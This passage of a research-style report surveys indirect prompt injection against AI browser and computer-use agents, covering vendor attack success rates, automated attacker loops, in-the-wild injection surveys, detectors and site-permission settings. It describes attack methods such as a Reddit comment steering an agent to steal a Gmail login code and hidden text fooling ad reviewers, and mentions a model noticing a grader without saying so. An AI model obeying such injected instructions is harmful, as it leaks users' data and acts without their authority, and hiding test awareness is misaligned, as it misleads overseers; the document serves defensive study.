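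| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The pilot's safeguards halved the attack success rate in August, but against this attacker they cut it by only about a fifth on the Sonnet models and by less than a tenth on the other two. The tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the smaller reduction is that the new attacker could keep trying until something got past the safeguards.

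The improved safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4.5 with these safeguards was about four times as resistant as Opus 4.5 with no safeguards. Anthropic attributed the improvement to better classifiers and better handling of the model after a classifier flagged an attack.

These rates are shares of all the attacks each model encountered. Anthropic didn't say how many environments had at least one success in the 100 attempts, which is what a persistent attacker would care about. It warned that a rate of 1% was still a "meaningful risk".

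### Screens and browsers in the 2026 system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave very different results for coding and computer use. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model used a graphical screen with extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two figures equal 11/14 and 8/14, and a later card has 14 computer-use scenarios, so they are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

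The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives both kinds of rate. For computer use, Anthropic ran Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, for 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. For browser use, professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, with ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. Anthropic trains Claude on injections in simulated web pages, but it kept these environments out of training. A program in each environment checked whether the attack succeeded.

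The two tests also used different safeguards. In the computer-use test, Anthropic added probes, which scan incoming content for injections. In the browser test, it used auto mode, which adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The results below are for models with extended thinking. The percentages are shares of attempts, and the brackets give the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

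| Model | Computer use, no safeguards | Computer use, probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% |

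The averages don't show how uneven the risk is. All the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 came in one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. In the browser test without safeguards, it resisted every attack in 118 environments. Attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time in the other 11, so an attacker who finds a similar page won't need many attempts.

In the computer-use test, the probes stopped some attempts but protected almost no additional scenarios. With Opus 4.8, they cut successful attempts by more than a quarter, but the attacker still got through in eight scenarios, compared with seven without the probes (a difference that could easily be chance). Probes like these make an attacker need more attempts, which helps most when each failed attempt risks detection.

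Mythos 5 was easy to hijack through a browser but hard to hijack through a desktop. The attackers also differed, which may explain some or all of the gap. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, so Mythos 5 might have done worse on the desktop if people had written the desktop attacks.

Extended thinking had no consistent effect. It raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in a coding test. The coding test reused attacks that Shade had learned on earlier models, which may partly explain Opus 5's low rate of 0.56% there.

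Anthropic calls its tests "deliberately permissive" because real attackers usually don't know the exact target, and they risk detection if they keep trying. That risk matters much less to an attacker who practises in private, as Zenity did.

Two later Claude models continue the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. However, it refused malicious requests from users least often of the models tested. This is a different failure from injection, so the injection results don't measure the model's general safety.

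Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, followed in October. It largely matched Anthropic's strongest models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating graphical screens.

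### The zero in the browser test

With auto mode on in Claude Cowork, the attacks did not hijack Opus 5 in any environment. This is a good result, since the same attacks had hijacked the unprotected model in 11 environments. The Decoder's headline suggested that the model may have solved browser-based prompt injection, but the result applies to the model with those protections, not to the model alone.

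Cowork always runs with probes, even when the user hasn't turned on auto mode. Anthropic left probes without auto mode out of its browser test, to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. The table therefore doesn't show the risk for someone who uses Cowork without auto mode. For Opus 4.8, that risk lies somewhere between 31.5% for the bare model and 0.08% for the safest configuration.

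Anthropic also doesn't say whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks after auto mode had blocked them. This matters because attackers can target the classifier too, and Zenity got past Atlas's classifiers by studying what they missed. Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both the probes and the classifier. But a page that deceives the agent without giving it orders contains little for the probes to detect, so stopping it would depend mainly on the classifier.

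Even on similar pages, the true rate may not be zero. An agent that could be hijacked in one environment out of 50 would still complete all 129 without being hijacked about 7% of the time. Anthropic's injection results also omit how many ordinary tasks the agent finished with auto mode on, so they don't show whether the classifier blocked useful work too. Anthropic reportedly replied to Rehberger that auto mode was not a security guarantee.

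### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's December 2025 post on Atlas describes a method for finding attacks, but gives no success rates. The company trained a language model to attack its browser agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI describes a loop that works roughly like this:

1. The attacker model thinks about a harmful goal, such as making the agent send an email or a bank payment, and proposes an injection.
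2. It sends the injection to a simulator, which runs the target agent as if the agent had come across the text during a task.
3. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses these to find out where the injection failed, revises it and runs the simulation again. It can do this several times before it settles on a final attack.
5. The attacker learns from whether its attacks succeed, so it gets better at finding new ones.
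6. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that work, to teach them to ignore the injected instructions and stick to the user's request.

The third step gives OpenAI's attacker its main advantage, because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because a serious attack may take many steps, and it may not be clear until the end whether it worked. OpenAI says its attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies the company's human testers had missed.

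In one attack, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as the user's, and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls this example hypothetical. The demonstration had no real victim, but OpenAI presents it as a working exploit that its attacker found and the company then used to strengthen Atlas.

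OpenAI gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent, and used the attacks to improve its monitoring and the model's safety instructions. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after these changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they helped. On 11 January 2026, less than three weeks after the post, Zenity reported its WhatsApp and Amazon attacks on Atlas. Zenity may have begun that work before the update, but SecurityWeek reported in August that the problems were still unpatched. OpenAI's loop can respond quickly to attacks that its own model finds, but the company evidently took much longer to respond to Zenity's.

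OpenAI wrote that even with this loop, prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and the company aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned earlier that month that such attacks may never be fully mitigated, according to CyberScoop.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes a stronger criticism from Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido. He said automated testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem, that these systems lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. The long attacks OpenAI describes go well beyond obvious failures. But Eriksen is right that training on known attacks doesn't change the agent's access to the mailbox, so the next successful attack can do as much damage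 as the last.

### Google's synthetic web

Testing attacks on the live web is unsafe because agents might send real messages or place real orders. Live sites also change constantly, so engineers couldn't repeat a test under the same conditions. Google therefore tests Chrome's auto browse on a private imitation of the web, which it described in *Mirror Dimension for Agents* in November 2026.

Suppose the user asks the agent to download a podcast episode from their YouTube account. The request contains no web address, so the agent infers it and tries to open `https://www.youtube.com`. The test browser runs in a sandbox that intercepts the connection before it reaches the internet, and a local program serves an imitation of YouTube instead. The address bar still shows the real address.

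Chrome would normally refuse to load such a page, because security certificates are designed to stop anyone from intercepting a connection and impersonating the site. Google therefore installs its own certificate authority in the test browser, so the browser accepts the certificate that the local program issues for each site as the agent visits it. An attacker would need administrator access to do the same on someone's own computer.

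Google makes its test sites realistic because an agent that suspects a test may behave differently. If it becomes more careful, the test will understate how often attacks would work on real users. A web address containing "fake sandbox" or a shop with a broken checkout could make the agent suspicious. Google uses a team of AI agents to build the sites. One writes the specification, another writes the code, and others click through the site and report faults until it works properly.

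A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. In the alignment section of the Opus 5 card, separate from the injection results, Anthropic reports that the model voiced suspicions of a test less often than its recent predecessors did. But when researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found cases where it was aware of a grader and didn't mention it.

Google controls every imitation site, so its engineers can put an injection into an image, the visible text or an accessibility label at any point in a task. They can't do this on YouTube, and an outside researcher would find it hard to build so many convincing sites. The synthetic web still depends on Google's ideas about what attackers will try. Zenity bypassed several products' blocks with addresses the products' designers hadn't anticipated. A realistic copy of a shop would have exposed that mistake only if someone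 had thought to test those addresses.

### Checks by outsiders

One set of figures in the Opus 5 card comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with several developers, including Anthropic, and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark follows the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described and adds 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. The organisers kept 1,130 of the attacks that participants found, choosing ones that tended to work on more than one model.

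Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The benchmark replays a fixed list of attacks, which is a reason for caution about Claude's lead. Anthropic warns that such lists can give false reassurance, because a model may resist known attacks and fall to new ones. Anthropic also reported these results about its own competitors, though outsiders helped build the test. It ran Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have had some. That difference would favour the competitors, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead.

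Separate research gives the ranking some support. Seip and colleagues often hijacked GPT-5.6 Luna but never Claude Opus 5, though they tested Opus 5 on only ten tasks and with its default safeguards on. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 in that trial and in Anthropic's computer-use test, but it had the best score of any model in the browser test without safeguards.

The average attack success rate that a developer reports can be far below the rate on a difficult set of tests. Opus 4.6 carried out half of the attacks on the 50 tests that Liao and colleagues had picked for their high attack success rates, compared with the 17.8% that Anthropic reported for a single attempt on a graphical screen.

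Anthropic also tested earlier models through a bug bounty, in which outside participants directly attacked what was then the newest model. It was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card. A live bounty would have tested whether people could find new attacks on Opus 5, which the benchmark's fixed list of attacks can't do.

Zenity's work comes closest to what a real attacker would do. Zenity first reported its email attack on Claude in Chrome in December 2025, a month after Anthropic published an attack success rate of 1.4% for the extension with Opus 4.5. Both results can be accurate, since Anthropic averaged over thousands of attempts and Zenity needed only one email that worked. None of these outside tests covers Cowork's browser with auto mode on, so the evidence for Anthropic's reported success rate of zero in that setting still comes only from its own red-teamers.

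## Injected instructions found on the live web

Researchers, contest participants and developers wrote nearly all the payloads described so far. Surveys of real web pages have also found instructions that other people wrote for AI systems. Most target the programs that collect text for AI companies, and very few target users' accounts.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, sites).

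A search for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variations on an order to disregard earlier instructions, returned 27,860 matches. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, and kept the ones that functioned as instructions to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

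The researchers added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Because they searched for injection phrases, the added cases show more of the variety among injections but don't measure how common they are.

Site operators wrote about 80% of the Common Crawl injections. Only 220 (1.8%) were in comments or other posts by visitors, the route Brave and Zenity used in their attacks through Reddit and X.

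Just over half of the combined 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, metadata that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. An agent that reads the DOM, the accessibility tree or screenshots wouldn't normally receive these headers, so these injections can reach crawlers but not most agentic browsers.

Another 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of the injections were hidden, 236 were visible and most of the rest were gone. Their definition of "hidden" includes text with less contrast than accessibility guidelines recommend, which many people could still read.

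### What the text asked for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some have more than one, so the rows overlap:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce rubbish | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing the content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
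| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run a damaging command | 157 | 24 |
| Obtain a system prompt or secrets | 13 | 10 |

People who use the most common template ask the AI for random numbers. They mostly seem to want to annoy companies that copy their pages, and many say so in the same text. The promotional injections resemble older tricks for raising a site's search ranking, but their aim is to get an AI to recommend the product or cite the page.

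Injections that expose bots can affect people who use an agent honestly. Some job adverts contain an instruction for any AI writing an application to include a telltale phrase, so an applicant who uses an agent to fill in the form may reveal this to the employer.

Only 13 injections were written to extract information, and nine of those targeted the system prompt. The 157 damaging commands, such as orders to delete files or database tables, would pose more risk to an agent with terminal access.

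To test whether the injections work, the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in about 1.6% of 5,200 runs. The rate was highest (3.9%) when the model received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The models only had to write a summary, so these runs don't show whether an agent would have clicked on anything.

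### Google's 32% rise

Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place in its document, and had people check the results. It found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, search manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

Google classified a small number of injections as attempts to steal data, and others as attempts to wipe the reader's machine. These injections were crude, and most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

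The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is weak evidence of a trend among criminals. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it counted pages or sites, which matters because one owner can put the same text on every page. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, a single host had 540 pages with instructions for AI systems to treat it as the authoritative source.

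### Scams written for AI systems

Some of the cases that security companies report come from people trying to make money. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The scammers used tiny type, white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen, and a script that decoded the instructions only after the page loaded. A scanner that read only the original code would have missed the decoded text.

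That injection targeted an advertising platform's reviewer, not a browser agent, although people who bought the glasses would have lost money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed ad checker.

Unit 42 also found pages containing instructions for agents to send payments, reveal company contacts or destroy data. It ranks these attacks by what the attacker wanted, so a "critical" attack is one that would do great damage if it succeeded, whether or not it ever did.

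In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint reported ten more payloads, whose aims included financial fraud and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered them together with Google's findings, published the same week.

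Zscaler, another security company, found two campaigns aimed more directly at agents that take actions. In one, a site posed as documentation for a Python library and tried to get agents to make a payment. The other imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank, as SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* describes. In both campaigns, the attackers manipulated search results so that an agent looking for the real site might find the fake one without the attackers having to bring it there another way.

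### Injections that a working browser agent met

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A web archive, by contrast, includes many pages that no agent will ever visit. The pages the agent read include emails, shared documents and social media feeds, which Common Crawl mostly lacks. The paper doesn't name the agent, but its authors include Perplexity employees.

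The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added others that contained typical phrases. After they removed duplicates, about 1.09 million pages remained. Three models each judged every page twice, and the researchers kept a page if at least four of the six judgments were that it contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. This left 58,036 pages (5.3%).

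The researchers couldn't publish people's emails and documents, so they had a model replace names, addresses, brands and other identifying content with fictional equivalents. They left the injections unchanged but discarded those that contained other people's private information. They then made a copy of each page without the injection. After further checks, they had 32,187 pairs from real pages, and they added 6,488 pairs with synthetic injections from BrowseSafe, an earlier benchmark.

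About 36% of the real injections were on news sites and blogs, compared with 5% of the synthetic ones, while email accounted for 2% of the real injections and 11% of the synthetic ones. The researchers also had to add categories for methods they often saw on real sites, including fake policy updates and fake verification requests. Across the whole benchmark, about a quarter of the injections shared no language with the page around them, usually because the injection was in English and the page was not.

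The benchmark labels 16,707 injections as seeking an unauthorised action. Even if every synthetic injection were among them, more than 10,000 would come from real pages. That is far more than the archive surveys would suggest, but the labels describe only the requested action, and researchers testing the agent may have written some of the injections. Models also made the main decision about what counted as an injection, and they may have included prompts that people had saved in a document for their own use.

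The collection has 13,500 distinct injections from the last quarter of 2025 and 4,281 from the first quarter of 2026, so it doesn't show the steady growth that Google's figure might suggest. These counts also depend on how much people used the agent and how the researchers sampled its pages.

### Detectors and false alarms

Chen and colleagues tested 16 general models as detectors, along with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they had trained on other pairs from the benchmark. The table gives some of the results for pages supplied as HTML. The shares of attacks caught are calculated from the paper's other scores.

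| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |

The test mixes real and synthetic injections, and the overall scores don't show whether the real ones were harder to catch. Some models' detection rates varied widely with the format. GPT-5.4 nano caught about 95% of attacks in HTML but only a quarter in screenshots.

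Half of the test pages contain an injection, so the test understates the problem of false alarms. If one page in 124,000 has an injection, as in the Common Crawl sample, a detector that wrongly flags 1.4% of clean pages will raise about 1,700 false alarms for each real case. The true figure could be lower, because the clean test pages are copies of pages that attracted injections and may look more suspicious than most. But the deployed agent's classifier also raised many false alarms. By the standard of the six votes, at most about one in ten of the pages it flagged contained a real injection.

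Recognising an injection also didn't reliably stop a model from following it. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page when asked to act as a detector. The judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, including a change of tone, so not all of these cases were completed attacks.

### Revising the injections

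Most of the injections failed when the researchers replayed them exactly as found. They then built BrowseSafe-Adapt, which puts the page, the user's task and some invented private data in a sandbox and runs the agent. If the attack fails, one model diagnoses the failure and another revises the injection's wording, formatting or position. The search stops when a fixed check confirms that the attacker's goal has been met, or after 64 attempts.

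| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64, when the goal was a change such as a sent message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The first two columns of results cover 1,024 tasks per model. The last column covers only the tasks in which the attacker needed to change something other than the agent's answer. These agents lacked the safeguards of a finished product, so the rates don't apply directly to Claude in Chrome or Comet.

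Adding the BrowseSafe-Guard detector to an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cut the attack success rate within 64 attempts from 93.6% to 84.2%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished from 97.9% to 91.2%. The detector had blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, so its score on known attacks was a poor predictor of its performance against an attacker who kept revising them.

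### The record of theft

As of December 2026, none of these surveys and company reports documents a confirmed theft from a real user through a hijacked browser agent. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, comes closest, saying that the campaigns Zscaler reported caused financial losses. But Zscaler itself describes attempts, and Cyber Security News says that the fraudulent payments took place in controlled testing, so the OECD entry probably misreports a test result as a real loss.

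The surveys would probably miss a competent theft. A criminal can show the payload only to visitors that look like AI agents and give Common Crawl a clean page, or take the payload down before the next crawl. Khodayari and colleagues found that 66% of the archived pages already had their injections a year earlier, but they started from injections that were still online in October 2025, so short-lived ones had little chance of being counted. Their search also missed images, unfamiliar wording and most text in other languages.

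Private messages are a bigger gap, because an email is the easiest way to reach a chosen victim's agent. BrowseSafe++ includes some emails, but only from one agent's users, and only if the classifier flagged them or they contained a phrase typical of injections. An injection subtle enough to fool both the agent and its classifier would probably be missing from the dataset.

Serious cases may be rare partly because defences are good, and partly because few potential victims use agents. Suppose 10,000 people visit a poisoned page, 1% of them use an agent, a tenth of those agents are signed in to the account the attacker wants, and the attack works 2% of the time. The attacker can expect 0.2 victims, whereas an ordinary phishing page can try to fool all 10,000 visitors. If 30% of visitors used agents, the attacker could expect six victims, even if the agents' defences stayed the same.

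Google similarly says that attackers weigh effort against benefits, and that until recently even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful task reliably. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to automate their own work. The BrowseSafe-Adapt results also suggest that attackers haven't been trying very hard, since injections already on the web became much more effective after a few dozen revisions.

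## Logged-out modes and site restrictions

An attacker who keeps revising a payload can often find one that works, so some settings limit what the agent can reach when the model obeys an injected instruction. In a logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's signed-in sessions. An injected instruction to read the user's email may then lead only to a sign-in page, because the browser doesn't have the session cookie and the payload can't supply it. A site restriction limits which websites the agent may read or act on, so the same instruction may be refused.

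### Atlas without the user's cookies

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode from its launch in October 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* listed it among the browser's safeguards. In that mode, the agent didn't use the browser's existing cookies and couldn't enter the user's accounts without specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.

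In December 2025, OpenAI recommended ChatGPT Atlas's logged-out mode for any task that didn't need the user's accounts. For other tasks, it advised users to limit the agent to specific sites that they signed in to during the task. The mode ended when OpenAI retired the browser, which it no longer updates, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.

### Browsers with their own cookies

Atlas had access to the user's logged-in accounts unless the user opted out. Operator ran in a separate browser, so it had no logged-in sessions until the user signed in there.

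OpenAI's cloud browser also runs on a remote computer. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the browser worked only on public pages and stopped the task if a site required a login or payment, which made it close to a permanent logged-out mode.

By late November, users could sign in through a form that sends the password straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model never sees the password and that a second model checks each sign-in request for signs of phishing. An injected instruction therefore can't get the password from the model, but the agent can still use the account after the user signs in. The session stays open for later tasks, so a user who wants a logged-out browser again has to clear its cookies. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the settings allow this for one site or all sites.

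The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own cookies, separate from Chrome's. But as of July 2026, ChatGPT could suggest switching to Chrome when the user was already signed in to a site there, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A user who accepts gives the agent access to accounts that the built-in browser had kept from it.

### What an agent without logins can still leak

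A logged-out agent could still leak personal details included in the user's request. If a user asks it to book a clinic appointment and gives their date of birth and symptoms, an injected instruction could make the agent type those details into the wrong site. The planted form fields in *EIA* could also capture them.

If the user approves a sign-in halfway through a task, the agent has access to that account during every page visit afterwards. Doing the research first and signing in last helps only partly, because an instruction from an earlier page can still be in the agent's context.

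The agent's memory can also reveal things about the user. If browser memories were on, Atlas's agent could use them to learn about sites the user had visited. The examples in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* are harmless, such as finding dinner recipes on a particular site, but a record of visits to a clinic's site would be more sensitive. OpenAI stored these memories separately from cookies, so withholding cookies from the agent didn't by itself remove the memories. Users could keep individual pages out of ChatGPT's memories by hiding those pages from it.

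Connected apps can also give an agent access to a user's accounts when its browser is logged out. For example, OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to track a package with details from a connected email account. An agent with that connection can read the user's mail without a Gmail cookie.

A logged-out browser on the user's own computer may still reach other programs there. Zenity's localhost attacks used tools with little protection, so logging the user out of websites wouldn't necessarily have stopped the attacks. A browser on a remote machine doesn't have the same access.

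### Site permissions in Claude and ChatGPT

Claude in Chrome works with the accounts the user is already signed in to, so it relies more on permissions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of August 2026, describes three modes:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before each action. In the newer side panel, the user can allow the action once, allow everything on that website, or refuse.
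- In "Automatically approve", Claude checks its own actions for safety and pauses only when it needs the user. This is the default in the newer side panel.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause for approval and no automatic check reviews its actions.

A standing permission for a website covers far more than the task the user granted it for. A user who lets Claude archive newsletters in Gmail has also let it open a message containing a login code. Claude still asks before a few kinds of action, such as downloading a file, but not before reading an email.

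Anthropic also blocks some kinds of site for all users. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported that these included banking sites. By 21 November, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* listed only adult sites and known sources of pirated content as examples of blocked sites, and Claude asked for permission before opening financial sites. Blocking pirate sites may keep Claude away from some hostile pages, but it doesn't protect the accounts an attacker would most want.

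As of late November, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks by default before using each new site. Users can instead have ChatGPT judge the address, or allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. They can also allow or block individual sites, and these choices override the general setting. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes similar controls for the extension, which uses a person's own Chrome, and puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the option to stop asking. Google's Agent Origin Sets are instead meant to limit the agent to sites related to its task.

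### Administrators' lists

A company can decide for its employees which sites Claude may use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, as of 1 November 2026, describes an allowlist and a blocklist of sites, which apply to both the Chrome extension and the browser built into Claude Cowork.

The lists restrict only Claude. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page loads with a warning banner, but Claude's tools don't work on it.

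Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist. This is good advice because an employee will probably complain if Claude can't use a site missing from the allowlist, while nobody may notice that Claude can use a site the administrator forgot to block.

The extension is on by default for companies on Anthropic's Team plan, and on the Enterprise plan unless the company has already turned it off. It is off by default for organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Even after an owner at one of these organisations turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the site policy.

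### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers an optional setting for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. As of 13 November 2026, it turns off agent mode and deep research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and limits web browsing to cached pages, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

Several attacks on Comet stole data by making the agent open a web address that contained it. Lockdown Mode blocks this route by limiting ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages, which ChatGPT can read without sending a live request outside OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The mode also restricts images from the web, because an image's address can carry data in the same way. A payload in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

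Lockdown Mode has gaps. Users can turn it off for a single chat. It doesn't change Codex's network access, so Codex can presumably still use live sites through its Chrome extension. In company workspaces, it leaves some connected apps available, and administrators have to decide which ones are safe. OpenAI advises them not to enable actions with results an attacker might see. For example, an app that can post to a public project page could leak data even with live browsing turned off.

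### The stolen login code under each setting

Chaikin and Sahib's attack on Comet is a useful test of logged-out modes and site restrictions because it used several of the user's logins. A Reddit comment made the agent read the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, request a login code, read the code in Gmail and post it on Reddit.

Suppose a user asks each product below to summarise the same Reddit page. The user is signed in to all three sites in their everyday browser, the model obeys the comment, and no classifier stops it.

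| Setting | Where the theft fails | What could let it through |
|---|---|---|
| User's own browser, no site limits | Nowhere | Nothing more needed |
| Atlas, logged-out mode (now retired) | The Perplexity account page, and again at Gmail | The attacker already knows the email address, and the user approves a Gmail sign-in |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, July 2026 | The first page that needs a login | A connected email app |
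| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 defaults | A request to use a new site, or a sign-in page | Permissions and sign-ins left from earlier tasks |
| Claude in Chrome, "Manually approve" | The first action the user refuses | Standing permission for the sites |
| Claude in Chrome, blocked categories alone | Nowhere, because none of the three sites is in a named category | Nothing more needed |
| Claude in Chrome, allowlist without Gmail | Gmail, if not earlier | An administrator adds Gmail for other work |
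| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | The Perplexity account page, because ChatGPT can't open it live | The user turns the mode off for that chat |

Claude's default mode, "Automatically approve", isn't in the table because it relies largely on an automatic check to detect that reading Gmail is unrelated to summarising Reddit.

The Gmail login matters most, as it did when Zenity took over a Slack account. An attacker who already knows the victim's email address can use their own computer to request a code, so the agent only has to read the code in Gmail and send it out. The agent can send it without a Reddit login if it can open a web address on the attacker's site.

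The attack also used a Perplexity address with an extra full stop, which a blocklist that compares site names exactly might miss. But the trick wouldn't get an attacker into a blocked Gmail account, because the browser wouldn't send the user's Gmail cookie to the altered address.

### Hostile content on approved sites

An allowlist doesn't block malicious instructions that attackers can place on approved sites, for example in Reddit comments, wiki pages, shared documents or adverts. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak as an example of an attack through a trusted service. In that attack, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data through images and links.

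They built their tool, released in May 2026, to test agents that may visit only approved sites. Most benchmarks put payloads on imitation pages, which such an agent can't open. If the testers add those pages to the allowlist, they are no longer testing the company's real policy. IPI-proxy leaves the list alone and changes real pages on their way to the agent:

1. The agent requests a page from an approved site, and the proxy passes the request on unchanged.
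2. The site sends back its real page.
3. The proxy chooses one of 820 payloads, which the researchers collected from six earlier benchmarks. It puts the payload in a code comment, in invisible text or in a paragraph of ordinary prose.
4. It inserts the result at one of six places in the page, such as the sidebar or footer, and sends the altered page to the agent.
5. If the agent obeys an instruction to contact a tracking server, the server records the contact as a successful theft.

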